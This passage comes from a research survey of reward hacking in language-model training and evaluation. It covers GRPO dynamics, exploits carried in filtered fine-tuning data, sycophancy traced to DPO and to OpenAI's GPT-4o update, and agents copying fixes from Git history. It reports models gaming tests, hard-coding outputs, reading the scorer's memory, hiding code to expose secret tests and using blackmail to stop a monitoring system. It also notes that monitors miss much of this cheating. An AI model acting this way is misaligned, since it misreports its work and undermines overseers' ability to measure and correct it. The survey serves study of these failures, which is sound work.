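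At a rate of 0.09%, with 256 responses per step, an attempt occurs about once every four steps. A constant rate would have produced roughly 20 attempts in the first 80 to 100 steps. Even 20 attempts can have a large effect because a rare success stands out in its GRPO group. If one response in a group of 16 passes and the other 15 fail, its score is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight of the others also pass, its score is only 0.9 standard deviations above. Medium and hard problems produce many groups in which a small model has no honest success.

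Some of the 79% may reflect confusion, since the model hacked only about 21% of the time when a more detailed prompt made clear that the evaluation function should raise errors. The 21% figure comes from a single run. A later version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds an environment that partly rewards a model for sycophancy in medical conversations.

Ariahw and colleagues also used a perfect detector to remove every hack from the updates. Hacking still rose to 0.9%, although no hack had ever earned a reward. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function still earned rewards, and this behaviour became more common. When they penalized hacks instead of removing them, the rate stayed at about 0%. Filtering exploits out of the data can therefore leave in place the behaviour that leads to them.

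A larger KL weight can also prevent useful learning. On coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), it reduced hacking largely for this reason, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning.

Deng and colleagues used the same loophole in most of their runs, and their repeated runs show how much the time of discovery varies by chance. They split ten runs of each training recipe into two groups of five and used one group to predict when hacking would become dominant in the other. The median prediction was off by 24% on average. They also used their simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs with the loophole still in place, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with these orderings than with four ordinary ones.

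### How rare an exploit can be

The LeetCode loophole takes a single response and starts out about 140 times as likely as the four-action exploit. Live training may be much slower to find rarer exploits. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted-training company Prime Intellect, reports a series of small experiments on this question. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and gave it a hidden bonus if a story contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned.

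| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. The table supports this down to about one story in 600, but the lowest estimates are rough. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 stories. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

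All of these words are much more common than the four-action exploit. A run of 100 steps with 128 responses each would contain that exploit 0.08 times on average, and the first copy would take about 1,250 steps to appear. An exploit that is "only slower" to emerge can therefore still fail to appear in any run that a developer can afford.

The hidden word also spread more slowly when the model could increase its reward by improving at the intended task. In a second set of experiments, the model wrote short texts under formal constraints, such as using no commas, and the hidden word was "silver". When the model earned the ordinary reward only for meeting every constraint, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half the responses after 38 steps. This took 77 steps when the reward was the average over seven constraints, which the model could improve gradually, and 47 steps when the only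 constraint was so easy that the model always met it.

The last result seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that no exploit spread on easy problems. But their judge only accepted or rejected answers, while Prime Intellect's bonus came on top of a perfect ordinary score. Pass/fail tests resemble Lyu's judge, so with them exploits should spread mainly on problems the agent can't yet solve.

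EleutherAI, a research group, used importance sampling to estimate an exploit's probability before it appears in training. This method makes a rare event common, then corrects the estimate for the change. In the four-action example, a researcher could start 10,000 episodes from the state after the second action. The last two actions have a joint probability of 0.25%, so about 25 of these episodes would complete the exploit. Multiplying 25/10,000 by the 0.25% probability of the first two actions gives 6.25 in a million. Estimating this by running episodes from the start would take millions of them.

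The method requires an opening that leads to the exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on known exploits and used the copy's reasoning as openings for the original model. Early in training, the resulting estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. The estimates miss routes to the exploit that the chosen openings don't cover, and the method can't produce one for exploits that nobody has thought of.

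### Models that knew the hacks in advance

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding environments also became misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with an open model in *Shallow Beliefs*. They write that the system prompt gave Anthropic's models hints about the hacks, and that other versions of the study trained the model on synthetic documents about reward hacking before reinforcement learning. The study is therefore better evidence of how quickly training amplifies a known exploit, and what follows from that, than of whether a model would find one without help.

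Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases. The model could hack by ending the program before any test ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the system prompt hinted at these hacks. Some runs never learned to hack. In those that did, the hacking rate reached about 100% by the end of the 24 training steps. The models from these runs also behaved worse on unrelated tests, including one in which they could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system.

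In another condition, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped this would prevent the wider misalignment, but it didn't. The model did start hacking sooner and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The documents described hacks but contained no recorded episodes, so offline training on text about an exploit can make a model reach it sooner in live training.

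### A few exploits among thousands of recordings

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether exploits recorded from a stronger model affect later live training. In each problem, a model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one with the test. It can solve the problem, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The researchers also check the arithmetic against the original problem, which gives an exact true reward without a gold model.

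Eight models were first trained directly with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the files, while the other six improved at the arithmetic.

For the second experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter training data. About 190 of these (1.2%) were exploits that o4-mini had used when it couldn't find an honest answer. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the solutions they kept and then trained them with GRPO as before.

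After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. During live training, hacking rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, although neither model had learned to hack without the fine-tuning. Smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero. In a repeat run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. This control shows that the recorded exploits caused the hacking, which makes the experiment the best evidence that recordings can affect what live training finds.

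The examples may also have determined which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking without examples, changed the target in all its hacks and never the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way of cheating. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, and only the smaller one was prone to hack without examples.

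In a third experiment, the dataset stayed at 2,000 examples while the share of exploits varied. In three small models, hacking started latest when the share was 5%. In two of them, it also levelled off lower, at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% when the share was 10% or 20%.

The filter kept exploits because it checked only whether the test passed, and on harder tasks it could increase their share of the training data. If a stronger agent solves 10% of the problems honestly and exploits the test on another 1%, exploits make up 1% of all its episodes but about 9% of those the filter keeps. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* classifies this kind of filtered fine-tuning as offline reinforcement learning, so the result applies to offline methods as well as to ordinary imitation.

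The models also generalized to exploits that the data didn't contain. Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and let them see up to three of the test cases. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed these tests, a judge model classified 4% as hacks before any training and 41% after both stages. These hacks hard-coded the visible answers instead of rewriting a test file. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after live training.

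EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests more directly whether offline training generalizes to new exploits, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Researchers fine-tuned models on some types and tested them on the others. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models then used the unseen exploits more often, but Qwen 3 models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. Qwen models were also very slow to learn to hack through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. So an agent trained on recordings can produce an exploit that the recordings lack, but how readily it does so depends on the model.

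Khalifa and colleagues contrast their 1.2% rate of naturally occurring exploits with *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), where most of the examples are deliberate hacks. However, every exploit in their environment takes place in a single response, and no experiment described here tests whether a few recordings of a long exploit would have the same effect. The calculation for the four-action exploit suggests such recordings could matter more, since an exploit that appears in 1.2% of an agent's episodes after fine-tuning is about 1,900 times as common as one that appears in 6.25 per million.

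### Recorded states with live scores

Developers can also combine the two methods. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a language model's attempts to write and repair programs over up to three turns, then cut the recordings into partial episodes. During training, the model received a partial episode and wrote only the next program. The environment scored that program live, and the reward was the share of hidden tests it passed.

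In 10,000 recordings, the state after the third action of the four-action exploit appears about 1.25 times. If the agent samples 16 next actions from each recorded state, it completes the exploit about once per pass through the data (1.25 × 16 × 0.05), whereas the recordings themselves contain about 0.06 copies on average. The environment scores the completed exploit, so the agent learns that the last action is rewarded. It doesn't learn to take the first three, because each action earns only its own immediate reward. Ordinary live training rewards the whole episode and so reinforces all four actions.

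Chen and colleagues prove that their objective approximates live training over several turns, with a gap of at most order T·√η, where T is the number of turns and η is the largest KL divergence from the recording policy in any state. To perform the four-action exploit half the time, an agent must take each action 84% of the time instead of 5%, which is a KL divergence of about 2.1. Ignoring constants, the bound is then 4·√2.1 ≈ 5.8, but rewards can't exceed 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful for an agent that has learned such an exploit.

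Their experiments also show how recorded states limit what a model can learn. When a program failed a test, the environment showed the model the failing test, and in the recordings the test was always right. The researchers then evaluated the models on 184 problems in which they had swapped the expected outputs of two tests. Models often abandoned a correct program to satisfy a wrong test. A judge model found 229 such errors for Qwen3 8B before training and 855 after. Hard-coded answers made up about a third of these errors before training and more than half after.

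The recordings may not be the only cause of this increase, because the researchers had first trained the model online on single attempts. A model that writes more correct programs also has more chances to break one. The remedy, however, was to add to the recorded data. The researchers reran recorded programs against wrong tests and trained on about 6,900 of the resulting partial episodes as well. The number of errors fell to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark of newer problems, possibly because it had become too reluctant to follow feedback.

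Chen and colleagues compare their model with published results from multi-turn live training. After three rounds of feedback, their Qwen3 8B solved 34.9% of problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% for two live methods. They warn that the methods used different training data and settings, so the comparison isn't controlled. The scores also measure only correctness, not whether the models exploited the reward.

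### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same agent on recordings and in a live environment, with the same loophole, and compares the exploits that result. Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers would build a code environment with a known exploit of four actions, each with a starting probability of about 7%. The exploit would then appear in 24 of every million episodes, and live training would take about 42,000 episodes to find it on average. That is about 160 steps of 256 episodes, within the 200 steps of the LeetCode runs. They would start from the same agent and train it in several ways:

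- offline, on 10,000 of its own recorded episodes, after deleting any that contain the whole exploit
- offline, on the same recordings with 10 or 100 replaced by a stronger agent's exploits
- on recorded states with live scores for the next action
- live, from start to finish
- offline, on a shuffled record of the live run, as Tang and colleagues did with summaries

Researchers would repeat every condition in a copy of the environment without the loophole. In the first condition, the recordings would follow the same distribution in both copies, so any systematic difference between the agents would indicate a mistake in the setup. If the offline agent used the exploit equally often in both copies, the cause would be generalization or stitching. The live agent should use the exploit only in the copy that rewards it.

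Experiments comparing offline and online agents would need at least ten random seeds per condition, because the onset of the exploit varied so much in Deng and colleagues' runs. They would compare agents at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of steps. They should also count how often each agent completes the first one, two or three actions of the exploit, because an offline agent could come close to the exploit without ever using it during the test.

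## Observations: exploits in models that laboratories have trained and released

Developers seldom train a released model with only one of the methods compared so far. A common recipe in 2025 and 2026 began with supervised fine-tuning and ended with online reinforcement learning, and some developers added offline preference training in between. An exploit in the finished model can come from any of these stages, and few developers publish enough detail to show which one.

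### Offline training in the middle, online training at the end

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published an unusually full record of its Olmo 3 models, including the data and checkpoint from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pretraining for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers. Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on examples with written-out reasoning, then ran DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, and finally used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model samples answers and programs check them. This last stage also covered general chat, where no program can tell whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

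The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. Ai2 first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
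| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Offline DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points. The longer online run erased all of that gain, while mathematics and instruction following improved. The scores don't show whether the policy had learned to satisfy the checkers in ways that made its answers worse for readers or had forgotten some of what DPO taught it.

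Other developers go straight to online training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, using the company's January 2025 report. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and formatting. For R1, it added a small amount of human-designed data to fix the form of the output and raise performance. Ai2 trained a similar variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, to study how pretraining data affect reinforcement learning.

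According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning is online, but it uses several reward signals, whose weights OpenAI chooses.

### Sycophancy from an offline stage

Ai2's checkpoints let researchers trace an increase in sycophancy to a single training stage, DPO. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then objected with one of 11 messages such as "That's wrong!". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same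 through later reinforcement learning.

The DPO data contained about 260,000 pairs. Only 4% came from conversations with several turns, and only 11 pairs included a user correcting a fact. The preferred response did not give in to a false objection in any of those 11. The explanation lies in which models wrote the pairs. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected response. When Blank and colleagues gave both models the same test, the larger one gave in 22.5 times as often.

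The formula for the optimal policy shows why this matters. If model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)), where p_C and p_R are the two models' probabilities. The optimal policy is then

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x))^(1/β)

Anything that C does more often than R becomes more common, intended or not. If the pairs had included conversations with objections, a policy with a 12% sycophancy rate would have ended at 75% or more at β = 1. The actual pairs included no such conversations, but training on them alone still produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 policies trained on pairs from different models, the logarithm of the two models' sycophancy ratio explained 76% of the variation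 in the trained policies' rates.

Nobody could have found this inherited exploit by reading the data. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had flagged made little difference. Six other losses that contrast a good response with a bad one, including IPO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase.

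DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. For Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 model, a GPT-based judge chose the preferred responses from the outputs of many models, and sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy came from online training. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

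In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second post, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

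A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, user feedback adds 2 points, and training uses a weighted average of the two. With 30% of the weight on user feedback, flattery lowers the reward by 0.1 points (0.3 · 2 − 0.7 · 1 = −0.1). With 40%, it raises the reward by 0.2 points. If the reference policy flatters 10% of the time and β = 0.05, the optimal policy flatters 1.5% of the time with the 30% weight and 86% of the time with the 40% weight.

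OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of the checks it required before release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who got the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The exploit seems to come mostly from user feedback. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and the A/B tests suggest the same. If the policy had exploited a weakness in the scorer by giving answers that users disliked, their ratings in the A/B tests would probably have fallen. But users, whose feedback supplied the reward, also approved of the result. Gold-model experiments likewise miss exploits inherited from the labels when the same model labels the data and judges the outcome.

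Online training could still have made GPT-4o more flattering than any answer users had rated. OpenAI gave no figures in either post for how often the rated answers flattered users, or how often GPT-4o did so before and after the update. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' preferences and how much the training added.

### From a reward signal to goblins

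OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a better candidate for a discovered exploit, though a harmless one: its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was strongest among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

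OpenAI had trained this personality with its own reward signal. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Nobody had meant to reward mentions of creatures, so this looks like a discovered exploit. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the signal, so creature metaphors may already have been common in the examples it used.

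The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to samples with them. Deng and colleagues measured a similar spillover between coding problems. The next model also inherited the exploit that online training had amplified. Developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

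### Fixes copied from the repository

Developers of coding agents have seen exploits appear in live environments. Many of these environments come from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software projects, or follow its design. Some copies of these projects' repositories still contained the later commit that fixed the bug, so an agent could find the fix in the Git history, for example with "git log --all".

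The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a reinforcement learning run with Qwen3-32B in environments that still exposed future commits. The developers counted the commands the model used to try to view those commits. They repaired the environments for MiMo-V2-Flash and report that it showed no reward hacking.

Alibaba's Qwen team went through several rounds of repairs. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), many new ways of hacking emerged in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Agents reconnected the local copy of a project to GitHub or downloaded its history with other tools. After improving its blocker, the team manually inspected the agents' episodes and found that reward hacking had effectively disappeared. This sequence fits the conditions described earlier for reaching an exploit, since blocking one route doesn't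 remove the reward for the others, and a longer run gives the policy more chances to sample them.

In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents took fixes from Git history and from leftover copies of the code. On one task, an agent copied the missing function from a build directory. On another task, during an evaluation, an agent recovered the code from a parallel source directory and repaired the import errors. The developers deleted these copies. They also restored the test files before scoring so that agents couldn't alter the tests.

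These reports come closest to evidence that models discover exploits during large-scale training, because the developers saw the exploits in training episodes with live rewards. The exploits are much easier to reach than the four-action exploit in the previous section, because any model trained on text about software development can search a project's history, and doing so is often a sensible step in honest work.

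### Cheating on evaluations

Outside evaluators usually can't watch training, so they measure what finished models do. METR, an organization that tests how well AI agents complete long software and research tasks, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite, HCAST. On a second suite, RE-Bench, it cheated in at least 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the agent read the whole scoring function, which probably made exploits easier to find and the agent more likely to use them.

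In one task, o3 had to write a faster program. The code it submitted searched the scoring process's memory for the correct result, returned that result, and disabled the timer's synchronization so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

Instructions did little to stop o3 from planning to cheat. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3 first proposed a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat, 70% when it asked o3 not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, each figure has a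 standard error of up to about 10 points, so these differences could be chance.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easier to count by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They either altered one expected output or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also discarded altered tests that either the original fix or an empty one could pass.

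The table gives results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, under different conditions.

| Tasks | Condition | Share of tasks on which GPT-5 cheated |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one altered output | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting tests | Looser prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting tests | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting tests | Strict prompt, with the option to stop and alert a person | 9% |
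| LiveCodeBench, conflicting tests | Loose prompt | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting tests | Strict prompt | 1% |

The same model cheated on anywhere from 1% to 92% of impossible tasks depending on the conditions, so a single rate means little unless the conditions are also reported. Giving models the option to stop cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but they then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

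The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the tests, redefined equality comparisons, or made a function return different results on successive calls. This could be because the loopholes in each company's training environments differ, but Zhong and colleagues had no access to those environments.

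### How cheating changed one measurement

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

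| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

Counting every attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It says that OpenAI avoids training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but we can't tell from this in which environments Sol learned to cheat.

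Rogero collects figures from several evaluators on Anthropic's 2026 models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode suite. In June, the coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. That figure depends on the reviewing model's judgement. Looking up a known fix also breaks a benchmark's rules more clearly than it harms a customer.

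It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On SpecBench, more capable models hacked rewards less. In 2026, agents under evaluation also acted outside their test systems, in at least one case apparently to cheat on their assigned tasks.

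### Attributing a released model's exploit to a training method

None of these evaluations rewards the model for cheating. METR treats the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat during training, because METR's tasks presumably resemble the environments in which developers train models to score highly. This is plausible, especially since the Qwen and Xiaomi developers saw similar exploits during training. Rogero also cites a benchmark study in which models with more reinforcement learning after pretraining tended to cheat more.

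A model could learn to cheat without ever earning a reward for it. In Azarbal's experiment, GPT-4o-mini hacked more often after fine-tuning alone. A model can also learn about hacks beforehand from hints or documents, as in Anthropic's study of its production coding environments. METR suggests that a model could treat a difficult benchmark as a game in which finding a loophole counts as winning. Prompts strongly affected how often models cheated in ImpossibleBench, which shows that how a model interprets the task matters a great deal.

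Exploits are even harder to attribute when training combines several methods. If a company trains a model on supervised examples, then preference pairs, then live environments, any one of these stages could have introduced an exploit found in the final model, or the last could have amplified one that the first introduced. Blank and colleagues could attribute sycophancy to DPO only because Ai2 had released the checkpoints from before and after DPO. Other developers could run ImpossibleBench on their own checkpoints from each stage, and repeat the online stage with the known loopholes closed.

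Published rates also count only the exploits that someone noticed. METR looked for cheating in RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both a monitoring model and manual review of unusually high scores. Both methods caught the same two cases, the monitor alone caught two more, and the review alone caught one. If the methods miss cases independently, these counts imply a total of about six (4 · 3 / 2). The true number could be much larger, because both methods are likely to miss the same subtle cheating.

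Zhong and colleagues used tasks that could not be solved honestly, so they knew that every success was cheating. Monitoring models still caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86% to 89% on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks. If a developer penalized whatever the monitor caught, training would favor cheating that the monitor missed. METR therefore says that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour than Sol.
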